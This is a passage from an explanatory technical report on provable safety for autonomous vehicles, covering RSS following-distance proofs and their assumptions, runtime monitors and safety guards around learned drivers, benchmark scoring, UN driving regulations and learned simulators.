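Strauss and Mitsch also used a tool that derives a monitor from the model. The monitor checks whether the model allows each step of a simulation. In one test, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step after the proper response was due. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and the car then crashed. An alarm before a crash points to a fault in the controller. If the cars crash without an alarm, the model itself allowed the crash, and the sequence of actions leading up to it helps engineers find the mistake.

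The same kind of monitor can run in a real car and report when the car's behaviour no longer matches the proof. It could detect that a car was braking at 3 instead of 4, but only after the car had started to brake, when it would be too late to recover the missing 28 metres.

### Friction, slopes and slime eels

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined how RSS copes with physical variation. It confirmed the distance formula for common situations but concluded that the formula's inputs are very hard to determine precisely. Intel funded the study and employed one of its authors.

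A car's brakes can slow it only as much as its tyres grip the road. On a flat road, the hardest possible braking is μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Braking at 4 therefore needs a μ of at least 0.41. On a road that slopes down at an angle θ, the limit becomes

μg cos θ − g sin θ

With μ at 0.41, a downhill gradient of 10 per cent reduces the limit from 4 to about 3.

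Bends also use up grip, because the tyres have to push the car sideways. A car taking a bend of 200 metres' radius at 25 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of about 3.1 metres per second squared. If its total grip allows 4, it has about 2.5 left for braking. RSS handles curved roads by mathematically straightening the lane, which preserves the order of the cars but leaves out the sideways force.

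The two cars may also differ in ways that neither can observe. Koopman and colleagues point out that the lead car might have upgraded brakes or a driver with strong legs, and the rear car's brakes might be wet from a puddle. In snow, the lead car might brake on a cleared strip while the rear car, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice, so even an accurate average friction value for that stretch of road would be misleading. Their examples of sudden changes include a lorry shedding a load of slime eels and a boulder falling in front of the lead car.

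Planning for the worst case requires very long following distances. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance at 25 metres per second for different ranges of braking ability. If the front car might brake at up to 1 g, a rear car guaranteed at least 0.6 g of braking needs about 40 metres. A rear car guaranteed only 0.05 g, as on ice, needs 695 metres. Always leaving 695 metres would protect against this particular danger, but people would not want to use such a car or drive near it.

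They also found a gap in the formula itself. It compares where the two cars finally stop, which is enough when the front car brakes harder than the rear one, as the original proof assumes. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, and the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared but the front car at only 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car stops sooner. But the rear car gets almost 1.9 metres closer before its better brakes take effect, so with a smaller gap it would hit the front car before either had stopped. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

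The main proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill. Each region has its own limits on friction, slope and braking, and engineers prove safety separately within each one. Another part of the software estimates which region the car is in, using evidence such as the temperature or the weather forecast. The car might also test its brakes occasionally.

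This confines the uncertainty to the chance that the car has picked the wrong region. The structure is much like that of the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε is the probability that the world model is wrong at a given step. The proposal gives engineers a definite quantity to estimate and keeps the car from driving on dry roads as if they were icy, but it doesn't make ε small.

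A recent experiment with a different kind of safety filter suggests that the selection matters a great deal. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a filter that had the correct friction value prevented every violation on eleven unfamiliar tracks, whereas the car failed every trial without a filter. In another test, the true friction value was 0.72. The car broke its safety limits in 73 per cent of trials when the filter used 0.92, and in 17 per cent when it used 0.52.

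*VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model to adjust limits as the car drives, to address the complaint that limits fixed at design time are either unsafe or too cautious. Adjustable limits would probably suit changing weather better. But one premise of the proof would then come from a learned network, so the guarantee would be only as reliable as the network's assessment of the road.

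### Errors in sensing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a car following RSS could still cause an accident through a hardware failure such as a burst tyre, a serious software bug, or a sensing mistake. For these cases they give a target probability of one in a billion per hour instead of a proof.

A sensing system can miss an object, report one that isn't there, measure a position or speed wrongly, or misinterpret what it detects, such as the colour of a traffic light. These mistakes matter for safety when they change whether the car classifies a situation as dangerous. A "miss" is when it classifies a dangerous situation as safe, and a "ghost" is when it classifies a safe one as dangerous. A ghost can also cause harm if the car brakes hard at high speed with somebody close behind.

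Small measurement errors should rarely change the verdict, since a comfortable ride usually keeps the car well away from the limits. But an error that is small in percentage terms can still be serious. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead. If the software places the vehicle 5 metres too far to one side, the error is only about 3 per cent of the distance, but it may determine whether the software treats the vehicle as in the car's lane or on the verge. If the vehicle is in the lane, the car must brake at 3 metres per second squared straight away. The researchers therefore measure sideways errors in lane widths.

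Their main protection is a majority vote among three sensing subsystems, which limits the chance of a wrong verdict to 6cp². They argue that c, which measures how much the subsystems fail together, should stay low because different sensors fail for different reasons. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, whereas cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there.

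The argument is plausible but leaves little room for error. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake once in 100,000 hours, the system meets the target only if c is below about 1.7. If two subsystems failed together twice as often as chance predicts, the system would miss it. Testing can't easily measure c, because at these rates two independent subsystems would make the same kind of mistake together only about once in ten billion hours. The proposed 100,000 hours of data can only check each subsystem separately. Independence is a further factual assumption, based on reasoning about how the sensors work.

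*ScenicProver* (2025) shows how to make such assumptions explicit. Its example is an emergency-braking system that takes the median of three distance sensors. If the radar and the laser are as accurate as their manufacturers promise, the median is accurate too, whatever the third sensor reports. The paper states these promises as conditions and uses the theorem prover Lean 4 to prove properties of the software that limits the throttle. It uses simulation, aiming for 99.9 per cent confidence, for cases in which the manufacturers' conditions might not hold. Some parts of the final safety claim are therefore proved, while others are supported only by tests.

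### The dispute over what RSS proves

In 2024 David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI risk, used RSS to argue that people can prove useful things about physical systems. Engineers can estimate how often sensors fail, he wrote, and RSS specifies what a responsible driver does when the sensors are right. Provable code could then make a learned driver follow those rules. He said this would not solve AI safety in general, but that if everybody obeyed the rules, cars following RSS would provably have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

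Oliver Habryka, of the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, called this an obvious falsehood, because a car with perfect sensors might still misjudge its braking distance on a slippery road, misread the layout of the lanes, or have to leave the road to get around an obstruction. He accepted that the proofs were valid, but only for an "extremely simplified toy world". He thought the whole question for anyone promising provably safe AI was whether such results carry over to real roads.

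Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for events such as meteor strikes. The corrected claim is much weaker, because it is about who is to blame rather than whether anyone gets hurt. It is still too strong if it attributes crashes only to the sensors. The car that can brake at only 3 causes a crash even with perfect sensors, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also list hardware and software failures. Manheim replied that he had meant ordinary engineering analysis to cover brakes and slippery roads. That is a fair answer, but the result then depends on estimated failure rates as well as a proof, so it is weaker than he originally claimed.

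Habryka's term "toy world" accurately describes a model made of three equations and a few limits, but the proof is still useful. It reduces the vague question of whether a car follows safely to specific ones, such as whether its brakes can deliver 4 metres per second squared, which engineers can test.

The two also disagreed about pedestrians. Habryka first said, wrongly, that RSS didn't mention them, and later called the paper's treatment "extremely cursory". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do give rules for pedestrians, mostly through examples. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. Someone standing in the road might speed up at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, covering 50 centimetres, so an approaching car must be able to stop outside that radius. For someone running at 10 kilometres an hour, the researchers give a radius of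 roughly 15 metres, though their stated values seem to yield only about 5. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may drive at normal speed, and it isn't responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop.

Manheim took these rules as evidence that RSS requires careful driving near people. Habryka replied that a car could satisfy them and still drive recklessly if the assumptions about pedestrians were wrong. Habryka's argument is stronger, because the 50 centimetres depend on the pedestrian stopping after half a second, and a child chasing a ball may not stop. But Koopman and colleagues observe that traffic would come to a halt if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out. They would instead have the car slow down sharply when it sees a ball roll into the street.

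Another participant doubted that "cause" has a clear meaning. If a car skids on ice, for example, the city could have prevented it by salting the road. RSS avoids the problem by defining the responsible party as whoever failed to make the proper response. But that definition has awkward results. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a driver may depart from the proper response in a way that helps other people.

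Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a crash for which nobody is clearly responsible. A car is following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the following car hits the stationary one. The following car isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision.

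Tom Dietterich, an emeritus professor of machine learning at Oregon State University, concluded that safety in an open world can't be proved. Perception software has to recognise when it might be wrong. He considered this problem solved for random variation in familiar conditions, but not for things unlike anything in the training data. To notice that an object is new, a network must represent it differently from familiar ones, and he believed that nobody can guarantee it will. Prediction has the same weakness, since companies keep selling new ways to get around and animals such as kangaroos move unpredictably.

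Manheim agreed with that as a general claim but denied that it affects the narrower task of building a car that doesn't cause accidents. He is right about much of the prediction problem, since RSS needs only limits on how a new kind of scooter can move, not a forecast of how it will move. The perception problem remains, because the car must still detect the scooter and apply the right limits to it.

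Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that safety is proved on the condition that a stated list of assumptions holds. He also suggested measuring progress by how much researchers can shorten the list. Better engineering could remove some assumptions from the RSS list. For example, a car that regularly tests its brakes can use a measured value of b instead of an assumed one. The assumed limit on how hard the car in front will brake is harder to remove, because it depends on that car's driver.

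## Where explicit safety rules sit around a learned driver

RSS leaves the choice of path to the planner, so engineers could put its limits around a neural network as easily as around hand-written code. Mobileye builds its own driving policy on RSS. Waymo and NVIDIA also check or back up their learned drivers, but they don't mention RSS when describing these safeguards and give far less detail than Mobileye's 2017 paper. Explicit rules are also still used in training networks, in the benchmarks that score them, and in the law.

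### Waymo's validation layer

In a Waymo robotaxi, a network proposes paths and a separate validation layer checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop". It intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. It doesn't say how it divides the work between networks and fixed code. Fixed code can enforce a limit on cornering speed with arithmetic alone, but traffic law often needs interpretation, for example to tell whether a police officer's gesture overrides a red light. A network could interpret the gesture and fixed code could then apply the rule. Engineers could prove properties of that code, assuming the interpretation was right. The layer might instead be a second network that estimates how risky each path is,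 in which case one unproved system would be checking another.

It also isn't clear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but in its 2025 account the company lists signals for validating paths among the driving model's own outputs. If the layer relies mainly on those signals, it will also miss any pedestrian the model misses. Waymo doesn't list the rules or give any thresholds or a rejection rate. It also doesn't explain what the car does after the layer rejects a path, which matters because sudden braking can be dangerous with a lorry close behind.

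Waymo's evidence for safety is its driving record, as none of this provides a mathematical guarantee. In December 2025 it reported that its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver and had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence for the whole system on the roads where it operates, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end designs had fallen short of the company's safety standard for a service of its size. He gave no figures, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants others to meet favour Waymo because of its head start.

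### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, says that an end-to-end network does the core driving in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA while a classical safety stack runs in parallel. Its product page describes the classical stack as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". If that stack detects objects independently, as the description suggests, it could detect something that the end-to-end network missed.

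Aircraft and other critical systems have used paired controllers for decades. Chow, Richmond and colleagues describe the best-known general design, Simplex, in *Certified Control*. A complex controller normally operates the system, and a simple, carefully verified one stands by. Engineers calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe, and the system switches to that controller at the region's edge. The Boeing 777 similarly has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. For a car following another, the RSS safe distance could mark the edge of the recovery region, because it is the smallest gap at which the braking response can still prevent a collision.

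NVIDIA's descriptions of the CLA give no switching rule of this kind. The only account of how the car chooses comes from a small technology site, RoboHorizon. Its article *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path from the two stacks. It also reports that Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, said the car usually picks the network's path. Picking the better of two paths protects people less than a veto would, since both paths may be bad. A score that mixes safety with comfort could also favour a smooth path over a slightly safer one.

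*NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, an article by the consultancy Spyrosoft, describes a further safeguard called the Safety Force Field, a mathematical override above both stacks. It is NVIDIA's own rule, separate from RSS but similar in purpose. NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA system doesn't mention it, so the article is weak evidence that the car uses it.

The two stacks also share hardware. RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single chip and without lidar, so one hardware fault or a blinded camera could affect both. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so for now the driver is another safeguard. United Nations rules for such systems hold drivers responsible at all times and require them to watch the road. NVIDIA calls the design "predictable, verifiable" and cites the car's five-star Euro NCAP safety rating. That rating covers the whole car, including how well its active safety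 features avoid crashes, and is little evidence of how the car arbitrates between the stacks. NVIDIA states no theorem about the design, so a buyer has test results and certificates for parts of the system but no proof about the path the system chooses.

### A guard with published rules

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, give the details that the companies leave out. They took TransFuser v6, a trained end-to-end network, left its weights alone and added a small program between the network and the car's controls. The program reads the objects the network has detected, its map of the scene, the radar returns and the planned path. It then applies five rules:

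1. Don't drive into an obstacle on the planned path.
2. Keep to the speed limit.
3. Stop at a red light.
4. Yield early to a pedestrian who is in the way or about to be.
5. Don't steer too sharply for the current speed.

The first rule adapts the RSS stopping distance. If the obstacle is moving in the same direction as the car, the required gap is

d = v²/2b − w²/2B + vδ

where v and w are the speeds of the car and the obstacle, b and B are their braking rates, and δ is the delay before the brakes act. For two cars at 25 metres per second, with the braking rates and half-second delay used for RSS earlier, this gives 52 metres instead of 58. The difference arises because RSS allows for a car that speeds up during its response time. The guard partly compensates by blocking the throttle whenever an obstacle is on the path and isn't clearly pulling away. For oncoming traffic the guard is much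 stricter than RSS. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, it requires about 338 metres, whereas RSS requires 194.5.

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, but the guard uses a corridor around the planned path instead. Parked cars at the kerb lie outside the corridor, so they don't trigger braking. If the network plans to swerve around something, the corridor narrows so that the guard won't block the swerve. Inside the corridor, the guard brakes for any solid object the radar detects, even if the network has no category for it.

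The next three rules use the highest speed from which the car could stop in the distance available, √(2bd), where d is that distance and b is the braking deceleration. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, a red light is 20 metres ahead and b is 4 metres per second squared. The highest safe speed is then about 12.6 metres per second. The guard subtracts the car's speed from this and divides by a constant, say 5, to get −0.47. On a scale from full throttle at 1 to full brake at −1, the car must brake at roughly half strength or harder. The steering rule instead limits steering in inverse proportion to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts the permitted steering to a quarter, unless that would take it below a fixed minimum.

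If the network's command breaks a limit, the guard executes the closest permitted command. Each rule restricts either the pedals or the steering, so the guard can find that command by cutting each control back to its strictest limit. If the network outputs light throttle and a slight left turn at the red light, the guard applies half braking and keeps the slight turn.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in each pair contain the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones. On routes with unfamiliar objects, the share that the car completed cleanly rose from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent. On routes with familiar objects, it fell slightly, from 93.3 to 92.3. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes, with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7, and with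 vehicles from 4.7 to 3.3. In one example, the guard stopped the car from driving into a wall painted to look like open road. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers ran only the guarded version themselves and took the scores without the guard from a public leaderboard.

With the guard, the car drove too slowly on 92.0 per cent of routes, up from 72.3, and ran out of time more often. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, for example, the guard couldn't devise its own route, so it could only stop the car.

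Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections "safe by construction", provided that perception reports the hazard correctly. They don't give a proof like the inductive one for RSS. Such a proof would be difficult because the guard restricts the car only partly when the network is unsure whether a light is red, so the car might still run the light. The remaining collisions could be due to missed objects, the simplified rules or other drivers, and the paper doesn't separate these causes. They did measure fewer crashes with the guard, which also records which rule caused each correction.

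### Can provable code restrain a learned driver?

David Manheim proposed restricting a learned driver with a layer of provable code. A commenter objected that the layer would either make the car drive badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe.

Chow and colleagues had made a similar but more technical objection. They want a monitor to be verifiable, meaning simple enough for engineers to prove its code correct; honest, meaning it intervenes only when there is real danger; and sound, meaning it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor can't be all three.

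For example, a simple monitor could brake whenever enough lidar points come from something close ahead. With a high threshold, it may ignore a motorcycle, which reflects only a few points, while with a low one, snowflakes will make the car brake on an empty road. A monitor that can tell snow from a motorcycle needs sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify. Chow and colleagues classify automatic emergency braking as unsound, since it may brake too late. They think RSS can be honest and sound, but not verifiable, because it depends on the car's full perception system.

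The first half of the commenter's objection looks too pessimistic. The guarded car in Fail2Drive was slow, but it completed nearly as many familiar routes as it did without the guard, and more of the unfamiliar ones. The second half of the objection is right about every system described here, if "prove safe" means proving that a real car is safe on a real road.

A third possibility is a proof with conditions. Strauss and Mitsch's machine-checked proof covers any choice of acceleration within the RSS limits for a single lane. Code that kept a network's commands within those limits would therefore stop the car from hitting the one in front, whatever the network commanded, as long as the gap was safe at the start, the measured positions and speeds were right, and the brakes and the other driver behaved as assumed. So Manheim is right that provable code can restrain a learned driver, but that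 code depends on accurate perception, and the proof gets harder as the rules extend to junctions, pedestrians and police officers.

Chow and colleagues try to avoid having to trust perception. In their design, the main system must justify each action with a certificate made of raw sensor readings. For driving straight on, it selects lidar points that lie beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. A monitor checks that the points cover the lane densely enough and that the sensor's digital signature is genuine. In snow, the main system does the hard job of filtering out the flakes, for which it can use any network, and the monitor can easily check the result. The researchers tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow.

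The idea works well for stationary obstacles, but moving traffic is harder. At 25 metres per second, with the values used for RSS, the stopping distance is about 97 metres, so a car 58 metres behind another would fail this check even though RSS allows the gap. For the car to pass, the certificate would also need trustworthy evidence of the speed of the car ahead and a limit on how hard that car brakes. Even if the lane is empty, a cyclist at the kerb may move into it.

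### The case against a separate layer

Alex Kendall, founder of the British self-driving company Wayve, thinks adding rules to a learned driver is usually a mistake. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said people still ask for end-to-end AI with "hard constraints" or safety guarantees. He thinks systems that combine a rule-based stack with a learned one often get "the worst of both worlds", or just cost more and become more complicated.

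Some of the guard's results support him. When Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added the guard to TransFuser v6, the share of failed routes rose from 1.0 to 5.2 per cent on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that the network already handled well. Many of those failures were probably delays rather than crashes, but a passenger would still notice them. As the network improves, a larger share of the guard's interventions will be mistakes unless the rules improve too.

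Kendall says developers can't just add data "and hope that hallucinations go away". He says Wayve needs an architecture that is driven by data throughout but also "functionally safe", an engineering term for protection against faults in the system. He also wants a safety case for how the car behaves, meaning a structured argument supported by evidence. He doesn't describe either in the interview, and what the "safety expert" in Wayve's diagram does isn't public.

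He does describe cautious behaviour that emerged from training. Wayve's cars slow down in London fog, and at a blind turn they edge forward until they can see. RSS has a rule for limited visibility, and the network seems to have learned something similar without being given one. But RSS calculates the car's speed from an explicit assumption about how fast a hidden road user might be moving, whereas someone watching Wayve's car can't tell whether it has slowed down enough.

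With a guard like Patiño Idarraga and colleagues', each correction can be traced to the rule behind it, even though the network remains uninterpretable. Kendall considers it naive to expect an intelligent machine to be so interpretable that engineers can trace an outcome to a single line of code. That is a fair objection to demands for a fully interpretable driver, but it is less persuasive against this kind of guard.

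Tesla's public case also rests on the network. It is unclear from Elluswamy's and Musk's descriptions whether another component can veto the network's commands, and under what conditions. Tesla may have such a component, and Wayve's may be a good one. But outsiders can't derive a guarantee from a mechanism they haven't seen, and the available evidence for both companies is how their cars drive.

### Rules as teachers

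Developers can also use explicit rules during training and leave them out of the car. Tesla did a version of this when it specially trained its network to stop completely at stop signs. CaRL, the reinforcement-learning planner described earlier, lost reward for each infraction. Other researchers build hand-written safety rules into a teacher program that a network learns to copy. Guan and colleagues list rule-based experts and recordings of human drivers among the standard sources of training signals.

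Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, add three penalties to the training of an existing network called DiffusionDrive. The first penalises paths that leave the drivable area and the third penalises jerky movement. The second penalises closeness to other road users. For each point on the planned path and each nearby road user, the penalty is

max(0, D − distance)

where D is a chosen threshold. If D is 3 metres, a point 2 metres from a cyclist costs 1, and a point 4 metres away costs nothing. Training adds the weighted penalties to the network's ordinary error and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

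Since a penalty only discourages bad paths, Sural and Rajkumar also apply rules when the network runs. They take the path it ranks highest and make variants that differ by 5 per cent in heading or speed, or by less than a metre sideways. They add the paths it ranks second and third, score all the candidates for safety using a map and a forecast of other road users, and select the best.

Out of 12,146 test scenes, the number with a catastrophic failure fell from 653 to 340. Nearly all of the gain came from keeping the car on the road. Failures to stay on the road dropped from 448 to 154, while the score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. The map probably explains much of the improvement, since it shows where the road is but not what a pedestrian will do. The selection step also uses measures much like those in the benchmark, which gives it an advantage in the test.

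Waymo uses the readable list of objects and lanes to provide what it calls verifiable feedback for reinforcement learning. A separate system, the Critic, searches simulations and road recordings for poor driving, including breaches of traffic law and uncomfortable braking. Waymo then generates better alternatives for the driving network to learn from. Because the Critic is itself a learned model, the driving network is trained partly on another network's assessments of whether the rules were followed.

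None of these methods limits what the trained network can do on the road. A network that stopped at every red light in training will probably stop at the next one, but the rule is no longer enforced.

### Rules as scores

Benchmarks increasingly use explicit rules to test planners that rely on such rules less than earlier ones did. Sural and Rajkumar note that in the older open-loop tests on nuScenes, small "blind" networks that received no sensor data could beat the best systems.

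NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores a path on whether it avoids collisions and stays on the drivable area, and on its time to collision, comfort, progress and direction. A path that hits a pedestrian, leaves the road or goes straight when told to turn right scores zero. A blind network scores 65.6, against 83.4 for UniAD and 90.3 for DriveSafer. The second version adds traffic lights and lane-keeping to the criteria. The score shares its name and much of its structure with PDM-Closed, the hand-written planner, so researchers now grade networks with code originally written to choose paths.

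In its simplest form, time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite even if they are only 5 metres apart. RSS would require 58 metres, because the car in front might brake. A network could therefore tailgate and still do well on this part of the score.

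Engineers can use RSS itself to score driving. SAE J3237, an industry standard for measuring driving performance, includes a metric for violations of a "safety envelope" around the vehicle. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), by Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado of the self-driving truck company Torc, describes RSS distances as one way to set the thresholds for this metric. It classifies the metric as one that an assessor can compute without data from the driving system. An assessor can therefore use it on an end-to-end network that produces no readable scene description, as long as the positions and speeds come from another source.

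A benchmark's scoring rules can affect whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. Fail2Drive's main measure, the driving score, rewards progress along the route and penalises every infraction, including driving too slowly. The guard raised this score by only 0.6 per cent on unfamiliar routes, although clean completions rose by 15 per cent in relative terms. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. They have an interest in the answer, but they are right that under the current scoring a car can do better by driving further and then crashing than by waiting for a gap that never opens.

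### Standards and law

IEEE 2846, the 2022 standard described earlier, covers assumptions about other road users but doesn't prescribe how the automated car should respond. It also isn't a version of RSS. A paper in IEEE's *Working group materials* shows how several formal models use the same assumptions.

UN Regulation 157 prescribes the car's own behaviour, but only for automated lane-keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. A later version, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130.

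The regulation requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". If the system can safely avoid a collision without causing another, it must do so. This requirement matches the fifth rule of RSS almost word for word. The system must also obey the traffic rules of the country it is in and anticipate hazards such as vehicles cutting in. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the system must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk.

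The regulation treats a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent the crash, and the system may then make an emergency manoeuvre. It also sets minimum following distances. It describes three critical situations, according to Alms's paper on simulating them: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes. An amendment that UN delegates adopted in June 2025 restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025).

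In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. There are two texts, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Regulation 185 isn't in force yet, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

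These rules contain fewer calculations than Regulation 157. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft global regulation requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft and no required technology. The manufacturer must instead present a safety case, run an audited safety management system, and monitor and report on its vehicles after they go on sale. A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that both texts rely more on these measures than on strict tests with pass marks.

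An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under a proposed revision to the official guidance, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they make this comparison. They could use a model of a reference driver, like the one in Regulation 157, or an approach based on the system's behaviour, and neither would be presumed better. Presumably, one company could base its argument on RSS and another on millions of miles of data from an end-to-end network, and the authorities would have to judge both.

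Several rules now in use are similar to RSS but not identical to it, and they can require very different gaps on the same road. The table gives the minimum gap each rule allows for a car travelling at 25 metres per second. It uses the braking rates and response time from the earlier RSS example, and an illustrative two-second threshold for time to collision.

| Rule | Vehicle ahead at the same speed | Stationary vehicle ahead |
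|---|---|---|
| RSS safe distance | 58 m | 97 m |
| First rule of the neuro-symbolic guard | 52 m | 91 m |
| Regulation 157's test for imminent risk | none while speeds stay equal | 63 m |
| Time to collision under two seconds | none while speeds stay equal | 50 m |

The two lower rules apply only once a danger has begun to develop, so they allow any gap until the vehicle ahead slows down. Regulation 157 sets separate minimum distances for ordinary following. RSS accounts in advance for the vehicle ahead braking hard, and it is the only rule in the table with a published proof that a car obeying it will not hit the vehicle in front, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

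## Simulators: where learned world models replaced hand-built ones

Companies test each new version of their driving software in simulation before putting it on the road. A simulator has to produce a plausible next moment whatever the car does, so it models far more of the world than a planner does. For years, engineers and artists built these models by hand. Companies increasingly generate simulated drives with networks trained on recorded driving, though several keep an explicit model of the scene underneath.

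### What people built by hand

A simulated test relies on models of the road, the traffic, the sensors and the vehicle's motion (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*). In a hand-built simulator such as CARLA, people made all four. To simulate the cyclist and the delivery van, an artist would model both in 3D, and a graphics engine would draw the car's camera images. For lidar, the program would calculate where each laser beam first hit a surface.

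A programmer decided how the traffic moved. A script might make the cyclist pull out when the car came within 30 metres, while the other cars followed a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model. Vehicle physics then turned the tested car's commands into motion. A simple version gives the rate at which the car's heading θ changes:

θ′ = v tan δ / L

Here v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. At 10 metres per second, a car with axles 2.8 metres apart and front wheels at 5 degrees turns by about 18 degrees a second.

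Engineers could read and change every part of a hand-built simulator, but building those parts was slow. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, says that hand-made objects cost too much, lack fidelity and leave out much of what a vehicle meets on the road. Scripted traffic is also limited to the behavior its programmer thought of.

### From a recording to a simulated drive

Reconstructing streets from recordings is one way to avoid having artists build them by hand. In Gaussian splatting, a common method, software represents a recorded street as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the images they produce match the recording. Engineers can then show the same street from a different position, such as half a metre to the left. HUGSIM, the benchmark in Look's planner tests, uses reconstructions like this. The images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, because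 the new views include surfaces the cameras never recorded, such as the far side of a van.

Generative simulators predict new sensor data instead. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the usual formula:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ, c)

This is the probability of the next observation o, given all earlier observations, the car's actions a, and any extra controls c, such as the weather. During training, the network receives part of a recorded drive along with the driver's actions and learns to generate what the cameras recorded next.

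Elluswamy describes Tesla's simulator as its driving network with the inputs and outputs inverted. The driving network turns sensor data into actions, and the simulator turns past sensor data and actions into new sensor data. Both can train on the same recordings. Elluswamy says the recordings used to train the simulator don't have to show good driving, because it has to reproduce unusual situations too.

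To run a test, engineers connect the two networks in a loop. The driving network receives generated video and outputs an action, and the simulator generates what all eight cameras would record next. Tesla reruns old failures this way. In one, a person had intervened because the car came too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night. In the simulation, newer software passed at a greater distance. Engineers can also make a neighbouring car cut in while the rest of the scene stays the same.

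### The explicit scene under the video

Waymo's simulator keeps a compact, structured description of the scene. In the example Waymo published in December 2025, generative models produce all the camera and lidar data from that description. The description records a simulated cyclist's position numerically, so a distance rule could score the test without another network to find the cyclist in the video.

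The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a model that Google DeepMind trained on general video. This lets Waymo simulate things its cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant. Further training lets the model apply what it learned from 2D video to lidar data. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam clip into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded of the same scene.

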